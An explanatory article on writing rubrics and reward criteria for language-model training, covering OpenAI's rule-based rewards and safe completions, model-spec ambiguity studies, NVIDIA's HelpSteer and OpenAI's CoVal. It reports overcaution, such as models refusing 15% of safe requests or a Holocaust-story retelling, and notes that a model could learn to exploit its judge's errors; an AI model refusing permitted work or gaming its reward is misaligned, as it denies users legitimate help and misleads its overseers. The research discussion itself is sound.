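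That settles the question that had divided OpenAI's annotators, but the rubric also ranks soft refusals higher when they list no resources at all, which is debatable. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI described updates, guided by mental health experts, that help ChatGPT point people to real-world crisis resources when appropriate. A written rule can still be wrong, but the developer can find it in one place and change it.

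Errors can also enter at the first step, when each training prompt is assigned a response type. OpenAI did this automatically, and people agreed with the assigned type for 96% of the prompts labeled for soft refusal, 90% of those labeled for hard refusal and 85% of those labeled for compliance. When the type is wrong, the later steps reward the wrong kind of answer.

### Wrong answers made to order

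To set the reward, Mu and colleagues needed answers whose order of merit they already knew. They generated four for each of about 6,700 prompts. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, one answer was a perfect refusal, two were refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one contained the disallowed content. For a user who asks for malware, the four might be:

1. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
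2. The same refusal, with a remark that the request is reprehensible.
3. The same refusal, followed by a question about pizza.
4. Working malware.

A helpful-only model, which had no safety training, wrote all the answers from descriptions of the wanted behaviour. OpenAI then checked each answer against the propositions and with quality filters, including a moderation model that detects unsafe content. If an answer meant to be judgemental came out polite, the model tried again.

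This lets developers use the rubric to create negatives as well as score them. With the two flawed refusals tied, each prompt gives five ordered pairs, and the developer knows why the better answer wins in each. The first two answers to the malware request differ only in the insult, which leaves little room for shortcut features. The flawed refusals are hard negatives because they make the right decision in the wrong manner. The malware is also a hard negative because it competently does what the user asked. OpenAI's reward model for helpfulness did not separate answers like it from perfect refusals.

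Mu and colleagues used the pairs only to set the weights of their reward, and used the ideal answers for SFT. A developer could also train on such pairs with DPO. In either case the checks have a weakness, because the same judge model helps decide which synthetic answers to keep and later supplies the reward. If that model misclassifies a certain kind of sarcasm as politeness, sarcastic answers can enter the data as ideal ones, and the reward will then favour them.

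### Fitting the reward

The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each input $\phi_i$ is a probability. Most are the judge model's probabilities that a single proposition is true, and the other five are the probabilities that the answer belongs to each class. OpenAI calculates each class probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results to sum to one. There are 20 inputs for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should meet.

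The weights $w_i$ come from the synthetic answers. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

and training minimises the average over all pairs. This is called a hinge loss. It is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, and below that it grows steadily as the lead shrinks or reverses.

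As an invented example, suppose the helpfulness model scores the malware at 2 and the perfect refusal at 0.5. Suppose also that the judge model is certain the refusal is ideal and the malware is disallowed, and that only these two classes have nonzero weights. If the weights are 1 for ideal and −1 for disallowed, the refusal totals 1.5 and the malware 1. The refusal now ranks first, but its lead is only 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. With weights of 1.5 and −1.5, the totals are 2 and 0.5, the lead is 1.5 and the loss is zero.

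The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens, though by less and less. The hinge loss reaches zero at a margin of 1, so fitting doesn't push the safety reward beyond what the ranking requires. A safety reward that is too strong can outweigh helpfulness. When Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand instead, the models generally refused more safe requests, although some of the models were safer.

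Because the method has so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. If the policy changes, OpenAI can rewrite the affected propositions and refit the weights, whereas it may have to discard human labels made under the old policy. OpenAI still has to rerun RL to change the model's behaviour.

### Can the judge model apply the rubric?

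The method depends on the judge model assessing the propositions correctly. To check this, the researchers labelled each proposition by hand for 518 answers, then adjusted the judge's prompts to reduce its mistakes on them. They tried four sizes of model as the judge, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4. Average accuracy rose with size, from 44% for the smallest, which is worse than guessing, to 68%, 75% and finally 94% for the largest.

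The largest model was best at spotting threats and insults, with accuracy above 99% on both. It was worst, at 83%, at judging whether an answer fully complied, meaning it was complete and accurate. The judge has to know the subject to check this, so phrasing a criterion as a yes/no question doesn't always make it easy to judge.

If its mistakes were independent, a judge that is right 94% of the time would get all 15 propositions for a hard refusal right in only about 40% of answers. The reward is more robust than this suggests, because it uses probabilities and one mistake rarely changes the order of two answers. On synthetic answers held out from the fitting, the reward with the largest judge ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should comply with. With the smallest judge, the error rates were 5% and 33%. These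 error rates are somewhat optimistic because the judge had helped to filter the answers being ranked.

The uneven errors carried over into training. Models trained with small judges mostly learned to refuse, and over-refusals fell as the judge got larger.

### Safer or more useful

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on safety data from human annotators, and the third with the synthetic answers and rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They measured the share of answers with no unsafe content, $S$, and the share of safe requests that the model did not refuse, $U$. The F1 score combines these rates as $2SU/(S+U)$, which drops sharply if either is low.

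| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human safety data gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. In one case it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The model trained with rule-based rewards refused only 3% of safe requests but gave some unsafe answers. F1 weights the two kinds of mistake equally, but a developer who worries much more about unsafe answers than needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

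The helpful-only model scored 1.3 points below the top, a gap small enough to be chance. It came this close mostly because 283 of the test requests were safe and only 70 called for a refusal. The researchers also ran the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 86% of the helpful-only model's answers as safe, compared with 95% of the rule-based model's and 99% of the human-data model's. On these prompts, the rule-based model gave about four times as many unsafe answers as the human-data model.

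OpenAI's automated and human evaluations found the same model best overall, but the automated one reused the propositions and judge model from training. Although the test prompts were new, a model that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would still have scored well. The human evaluation avoids this problem, but its evaluators were applying their own team's policy. It therefore measures how well the models follow that policy, which outsiders might not agree with.

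Both models in the comparison relied on written criteria. The annotators for the human-data model had worked with the policies for months, and they scored answers from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, with 7 for a perfect hard refusal and 1 for anything with disallowed content. The models differed in how the criteria became a reward. The human labels were collected into a dataset and used to train a reward model. OpenAI's first attempt at this produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation, so the figures above come from a corrected version. The rule-based reward skips that stage and penalises an unwanted refusal directly. Sparrow's agreement scores are better evidence that specific criteria beat general ones.

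Rule-based rewards work best when good behaviour can be broken into statements that a judge can check. Safety refusals can be broken down this way, but Mu and colleagues acknowledge that essay quality mostly can't. They suggest combining rules for the checkable parts, such as a ban on slang, with human preferences for qualities like coherence. Their own reward already combines the two, because the helpfulness model still scores every answer.

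### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Its later methods use the written policy elsewhere.

For its o1 and o3 reasoning models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, instructs a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model with access to the policy discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and uses the remaining examples for SFT, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. After SFT, OpenAI trains the model with RL.

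This still left a sharp line between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two ways. The model gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused outright when the wording sounded more sinister. A policy that assigns the response type from the request alone encourages this inconsistency, because the decision depends heavily on guessing the user's intent.

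With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead. During RL, one reward model scores safety, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Detailed instructions for serious harm get $s = 0$, so their reward is zero however useful they are. Under the 2024 sum, a high enough helpfulness score could in principle outweigh the penalty. Helpfulness now includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. If a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1, while a refusal that adds useful alternatives might get 0.6.

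This reverses part of the earlier rubric. In 2024, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" was the ideal hard refusal, and adding anything to it was a fault. In the helpfulness scale that Yuan and colleagues use for evaluation, a hard refusal gets the lowest of four scores. Preference pairs that favour the short refusal over one with safe alternatives would now teach the model the wrong behaviour. OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. It used to refuse anything that resembled advice on wrongdoing, but now considers whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The new policy allows a general overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not an actionable guide. The model should still refuse users who state a clear intent to do harm.

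To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to requests related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's in 30%. Because the reviewers used their own standards, this result is less circular than one based on the training rubric. The automated grading found a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the harms involved were mostly less serious.

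The production models differed more, though o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many ways besides safety training. On prompts about biological risks, 43% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15% for the thinking version of GPT-5. A graded safety score can reward that improvement, while a "safe" or "unsafe" label is the same for all unsafe answers. OpenAI used safe completions in all its GPT-5 models.

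### When the policy is unclear

All these methods assume that the written policy gives one answer. Recent studies have checked this directly, and often it doesn't.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into rules for judging single answers. Five judge models then decided whether answers from WildChat followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half the cases. For a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Unanimity is a strict measure, because five judges who each depart from the common reading only 13% of the time would fail to reach it in half the cases. The rate for this rule is far higher because most answers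 to everyday questions indicate no desire at all, so the judge has to decide whether not expressing one counts as a violation.

Small changes in wording helped a great deal. He and colleagues had one judge model read each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 an even split. They then had a model rewrite the five rules that caused the most disagreement:

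| Original rule | Revised rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Must discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not promote or condone them | 0.27 → 0.03 |
| Must minimise long-term risks for humanity | Must prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.34 → 0.02 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but taken literally, the first revision is much weaker. A recipe for soup does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Agreement between readings may have risen because nearly every answer now passes. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent, so a developer who rewrites propositions to raise the agreement rate should also check them against answers it has already judged.

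A policy can also define clearly which answers are allowed but not which of them are better. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others just refused, but judge models found every answer compliant with OpenAI's Model Spec. A rubric based only on compliance would score these answers equally, although most users would not consider them equally good.

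The judge models also interpreted the Model Spec differently. Three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, checked 5,000 answers, and each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, the answering model had declined a request to use Gen-Z slang and emojis to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust. Google's judge classed the refusal as acceptable, polite pushback in the user's interest, while Anthropic's classed it as a violation because the Model Spec lets users transform text they supply. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

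They also found signs of outright conflict between rules. All five OpenAI models broke the Model Spec in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most with each other, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When very different answers all fail, the rules may be at fault. In some cases, helping the user went against a safety principle, and refusing went against the principle of assuming good intentions. But this evidence is indirect, since models can also disagree or fail because of how they were trained.

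Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, checked the text of the Model Spec itself for conflicts. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already ranks the levels. A Claude model then looked for conflicts within each group. To report one, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, show that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, the same model reported 221, of which only three were valid.

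Five conflicts among 405 rules is a small number, although the method may have missed some. In one, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for use by another program. One rule requires the model to return the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Two careful annotators could follow the Model Spec exactly and prefer opposite responses. Collecting more annotator votes can't settle that disagreement, so OpenAI has to decide which rule takes priority. Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to the Model Spec's developers, who have started discussing them internally.

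## Criteria for open-ended answers: NVIDIA's HelpSteer and OpenAI's CoVal

Mu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not break essay quality into yes/no propositions. Most requests to an assistant, such as for a travel plan, a story or a view on economic policy, are closer to an essay than to a refusal because many different answers would be good. Annotators still need to know what to look for. NVIDIA gave its annotators the same rating scales and order of priority for every prompt. For OpenAI's CoVal dataset, by contrast, members of the public rated and wrote separate criteria for each prompt.

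### Five scales for every answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a public dataset of 10,681 prompts, each with two answers. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users post their conversations. NVIDIA's own models wrote most of the answers. Annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five scales:

| Scale | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fits the spirit of the request completely | Helps in part but misses the overall goal | Misses the essence of the request |
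| Correctness | Complete, with nothing false or misleading | Mixes right and wrong information | Entirely wrong or irrelevant |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent throughout | Some contradictions or confusing passages | Incomprehensible |
| Complexity | Expert vocabulary | Needs a high-school education | A child could follow it |
| Verbosity | Very long for what the prompt calls for | Average length | As short as it could be |

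A 4 is a good mark on the first three scales, but on the last two it only describes the style. Giving length its own scale helps prevent it from being mistaken for quality, because a reward model that predicts all five scores can learn to distinguish length from helpfulness. The annotators' scores for verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset of 2023. Their scores for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so those two scales recorded nearly the same judgement.

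The guidelines add worked examples for cases that the definitions leave open. In one, the prompt is a question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, ending with "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. From the scale alone, an annotator could reasonably have preferred the full sentence.

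### How much better

Two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. NVIDIA therefore also had the annotators compare the answers directly, and it released those comparisons later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes the method. Annotators could mark either answer as slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid. NVIDIA gave them no option for a tie because it wanted them to look harder at small differences. The comparisons still showed a consistent winner in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

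The guidelines rank four qualities: following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. A format that the user asked for counts as an instruction, so ignoring it is a serious fault, while a missing table that nobody requested is a minor one. The guidelines also tie the strength of a preference to the kind of failure:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The answers differ only in small matters or taste, and are equal on instructions and correctness |
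| Better | One is clearly better but the other is still acceptable, for example when both are correct and one is better organised |
| Much better | One is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows all the instructions |
| Neither is valid | Both fail so badly that choosing a winner is pointless |

One example prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. The first answer follows these instructions, while the second uses capital letters and also states that exercise increases oxygen emissions, so the first is much better. In another example, both answers give the wrong time in Singapore, so neither is valid. If two answers seem tied in every respect, the shorter one counts as slightly better. A rule like this could have settled the necklace question that divided MultiPref's annotators.

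These labels can change the training as well. Anthropic's 2022 project dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by its strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A "much better" pair has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs, the reward model trained this way picked the right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.5% with the ordinary loss. But the weighting can give hard negatives too little weight, because an annotator who misses a subtle factual error in the rejected answer may call the two answers nearly equal.

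*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) publishes the 2025 guidelines in full. They use scores from 1 to 5 and put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness. Annotators are instructed to judge mistakes by their effect rather than their number. If a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England but gets both right, because the user asked about the winner. A plain checklist of facts would rank the second answer higher.

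### What filtering does to agreement

In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person labelled each answer. HelpSteer2 used at least three, and brought in two more when their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41. NVIDIA measured agreement with the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

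$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one annotator gave score $i$ and the other gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two scored independently, each with their usual mix of scores. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

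Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest scores for each answer. Agreement rose to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose scores still differed by more than two points, which raised agreement to 0.791. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations.

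Wang and colleagues made these changes together, so it is unclear how much the clearer guidelines contributed to the higher agreement. Some of the changes raise agreement automatically. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same answer, so keeping the three closest labels would give perfect agreement even though the labels were random. The effect is weaker on a scale with more points, but it still raises agreement.

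*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives separate figures for this step. Agreement in the raw comparisons was 0.489, and NVIDIA raised it by filtering alone, without relabelling anything or changing the guidelines. It kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. For instance, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, and their four-point spread would exclude the pair. This raised agreement to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

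So the high agreement after filtering doesn't show that annotators understood the rubric in the same way. The raw agreement is a better measure of that, and it was only moderate despite detailed written guidelines. Filtering can still help training, since a pair with no clear winner mostly adds noise. But the discarded pairs are also the most likely to reveal a missing rule or a real difference in taste, so a developer would benefit from reading some of them before deleting them.

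### Better reward models, for several reasons

RewardBench has a category called Chat-Hard, in which the reward model has to tell a great answer from a merely good one. Guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets and compared the results:

| Training data | Accuracy on Chat-Hard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 54.6% |
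| Open Assistant, written and rated by volunteers | 59.2% |
| HelpSteer (2023) | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 80.3% |

Anthropic's data has more than ten times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, so quantity wasn't the problem. The scales can't explain the jump either, because the 2023 HelpSteer data used the same five and did no better than Open Assistant. The two HelpSteer datasets differ mainly in the number of annotators per answer, the checking, the prompts and the answers, which came from several stronger models in HelpSteer2. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. NVIDIA also chose the weights for combining the five scores by searching for the best result on RewardBench. The weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Tuning them on the benchmark inflates the score a little, but it probably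 doesn't account for 20 points.

Separate scales also did not make the later reward models more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained on the helpfulness score alone got 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on all five scores got 92.4%. The extra scores can still help a developer understand why an answer scored badly.

HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and various languages. Wang and colleagues report scores of 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests of whether a model can identify the correct answer. Both scores were about 10 percentage points above those of the best earlier reward models. The scores come from two different models, one trained on the multilingual data and one on the English data.

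On RM-Bench, the English model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English model's drop is surprising because the guidelines had told annotators that length should usually have no direct effect and that the shorter answer should win a tie.

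A rubric doesn't control which answers annotators receive, so a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut even when no annotator rewards it. Developers therefore have to check the finished pairs as well as the instructions. The English reward model was nonetheless more useful for RL by NVIDIA's measures. Training with it raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the multilingual reward model. Some of that lead could arise because the judge model is also biased toward long answers.

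### Reasons in writing

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's annotators also had to explain their judgments, in 10 to 50 words for each comparison and 50 to 250 words for each helpfulness score. The guidelines ban vague statements, lists and first-person phrases, and require the first sentence to state the verdict in a fixed form. When explaining a score, annotators couldn't refer to the other answer, so they had to say what was good or bad about the answer they were scoring.

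The explanations can be used to check what the labels reward. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that 49% mentioned something related to correctness, 50% something related to coherence, and 31% length or detail. These counts miss reasons that annotators phrased differently. Even so, 31% is high for length or detail, which was supposed to matter only in ties, although "detailed" may often have meant "complete".

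Training on annotators' explanations worked less well than training on their choices alone. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA trained models to write a justification and then name the winner. The model trained with up to three human justifications per pair scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained on the same pairs to name only the winner scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model is better at working out for itself why one answer wins than at learning this from free-form human explanations. However, they tested only about 6,600 prompts and had given annotators little guidance on how to write the explanations.

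In 2025 NVIDIA had more success with models that write their own analysis. It used RL to reward them when their final scores matched human scores, and did not train them to copy human reasons. The best of these models reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, slightly above the ordinary reward models, but needed more than a hundred times as much compute per judgement. So far, human explanations have been more useful for auditing labels than as text for models to imitate.

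### Letting the public write the criteria

The HelpSteer guidelines assume that helpfulness means roughly the same thing for every prompt. That assumption is harder to defend for questions about polygyny or how to discuss homosexuality with a child, because people want different things from the answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record these differences in *CoVal*. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating means "do this", a negative one means "avoid this", and the size shows how much the person cares. Participants could also add their own criteria.

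Language models then removed entries that nobody could apply, such as "I like this" and a contradictory demand to be neutral and take one side. This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full version of CoVal keeps all of them, around 15 per prompt. The core version merges duplicates, drops conflicting criteria and keeps up to four of the highest-rated criteria for each prompt.

In the full version, the score of an answer $y$ is

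$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_i s_i(y)\,\bar r_i\,n_i^{1/4}$$

where $s_i(y)$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar r_i$ is the criterion's average rating, $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives popular criteria more weight, but only slowly. In an invented case, a criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people contributes $6 \times 2 = 12$ before the division. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 9 contributes 9, since participants didn't see each other's additions. One enthusiastic person can therefore count for nearly as much as 16 fairly keen ones. The core score is simply the share of criteria that the answer satisfies.

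### One question, thirteen criteria

One CoVal prompt reads "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn. The full version lists 13 criteria, here shortened and grouped:

| Subject | What the criteria describe |
|---|---|
| Stance | Arguing both sides and leaving the conclusion to the user; taking a clear, one-sided position; staying neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming |
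| Evidence | Data from pilots or studies; places that have used a basic income; historical cases with their strengths and weaknesses; statistics from other countries |
| Coverage | Where the idea came from; thorough positives and negatives; effects on the incentive to work; a payment that prevents hunger but doesn't cover every bill |
| Limits | Leaving out matters unrelated to the economy; hinting that poorer people are lazy |

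Two of the criteria have negative average ratings, so an answer loses points for taking a one-sided position or for hinting that poorer people are lazy. The other eleven have positive ratings. The averages settle whether the model should argue both sides or pick one, but they don't settle every conflict. Hitzig and colleagues point to a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion with a positive rating rewards leaving out religious commentary unless asked, and another rewards including relevant Islamic context. When the points are summed, every answer loses a little because it can't fully satisfy both.

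The list for basic income has a different fault. A full score would require the model to cover the history of the idea, foreign experience, historical cases, work incentives and a particular design of payment, all in reply to an eight-word question. Hitzig and colleagues note that such an answer would be too long. None of the criteria mentions length, so a longer answer can earn more points and loses none for being long. The four criteria on evidence also overlap, so a passage about one foreign trial, with figures, strengths and weaknesses, might satisfy all four and earn credit for each.

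The core version keeps four criteria: cite evidence from pilots and studies, give thorough pros and cons, don't imply that poorer people are lazy, and discuss work incentives. An answer of reasonable length could meet all four. But the core version gives no weight to people who would have liked a clear verdict, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

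Pruning doesn't always remove conflicts between criteria, either. For a prompt from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions, while another requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5's chat version got full credit for both. Its answer told the parent to treat everyone with respect and left a blank for the family's own belief, which fits the first criterion much better.

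### How well the scores predict people's choices

OpenAI tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. The 982 participants, 685 of whom had been in the original study, ranked three answers to each prompt: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite that incorporated criteria from the rubric, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scored one in a little over 60% of individual judgements. Disagreement between people limits how accurate any score can be. For example, if two people picked the same winner 55% of the time (an illustrative figure), the agreement formula for labels without written criteria implies that a perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match individual choices at most 66% of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged everyone's rankings first, the full scores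 put pairs of answers in the crowd's order 75% of the time and the core scores 76%. The dozen or so extra criteria in the full version added no accuracy on these answers.

On the four answers from the original study, agreement with the crowd was much weaker, at 61% for the full version and 58% for the core. The researchers warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the answers differed. OpenAI had produced the original four by simulating opposing viewpoints, while the later three were all versions of one popular answer. The rubrics may therefore be better at recognising improvements to an answer than at CoVal's intended task of predicting which side of a value conflict the crowd will take.

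The higher-scored answer also won much more reliably when the gap in scores was large. When the gap was small, it won only slightly more often than chance. A developer who uses such scores to create preference pairs should therefore leave out near-ties instead of labelling the slightly higher-scored answer as preferred.

### How to write a criterion

Even careful people write many bad criteria. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for reward models in which each pair of answers comes with a criterion that determines the right winner. Three doctoral students on the research team wrote the criteria and labels. They discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they couldn't agree on the winner. A vague criterion leaves the decision to the annotator's taste, while an overly specific one rewards a detail of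 one answer and fails others that are just as good.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which deals with questions about images, gives every criterion a single point to check, a reference to check it against and a weight. It also separates essential criteria from additional ones. The table below applies this format to the question about basic income. The drafts, conditions and weights are invented.

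| Draft | What is wrong with it | Criterion with a pass condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is balanced and well supported | Makes two claims, and an answer may meet only one | Gives at least one economic argument for and one against | 3 |
| Uses good evidence | Leaves "good" to the annotator | Names a real trial or study and reports a result from it | 2 |
| Cites the employment figures from Finland's trial | Fails answers that use other sound evidence | Covered by the criterion above | – |
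| Is thorough | Rewards length | Explains how the payment could affect people's willingness to work | 2 |
| Is respectful | Describes an attitude that annotators can't observe | Doesn't attribute poverty to laziness | Required |

A passing example and a failing example make the pass condition clearer. For the criterion on evidence, an answer passes if it says where a trial took place and what happened to employment there. "Studies have shown promising results" fails because a reader couldn't look up the study. Borderline examples, like HelpSteer2's two ways of saying no, are the most useful because annotators rarely need help with obvious cases.

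It also helps to phrase each criterion so that meeting it makes an answer better. CoVal's rubric for the question about rural Senegal includes a criterion that begins "Do not mention Senegal" and has a negative average rating. Annotators and judge models have to work through two negatives to see that the answer should mention the country. OpenAI rewrote all criteria in positive form for the core version.

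Weights determine how far an answer's strengths can offset its weaknesses. If the points are simply added, an answer that blames poverty on laziness can make up for it by citing two well-chosen studies. Making it a requirement not to blame poverty on laziness prevents this, because an answer that fails a requirement loses whatever else it does well. But a rubric shouldn't consist only of requirements. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a model to write criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. The model is instructed not to write too many criteria that only catch invalid answers, and to include others that still separate answers once most of the explicit requirements have been met. Preference pairs also need criteria that separate the answers. If the chosen and rejected answers both pass every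 criterion, the rubric gives no reason for the label, and if the rejected answer fails all of them, the pair is probably too easy to teach much.

### Criteria written by models

Writing criteria for each prompt by hand is slow, so several groups have models do it. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from labeled preference pairs. A model compares the preferred answer with the rejected one and proposes criteria that would explain the choice, both explicit rules and more general qualities. The researchers then discard rubrics that don't reproduce the original label. Their reward model, which uses such rubrics to judge answers, beat other models of its size by 8.4% across several tests.

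The check on labels removes criteria that point the wrong way, but it doesn't remove bad reasons that match the label. Suppose an annotator rejected the short, correct answer about leftover rice in favour of a longer one with the same advice. A model prompted to explain the label might generate the criterion "gives a detailed explanation". That criterion reproduces the label, so it passes the check, and the annotator's accidental preference for length becomes a written rule. A person can at least read that rule and delete it, which isn't possible when the preference is recorded only as a label.

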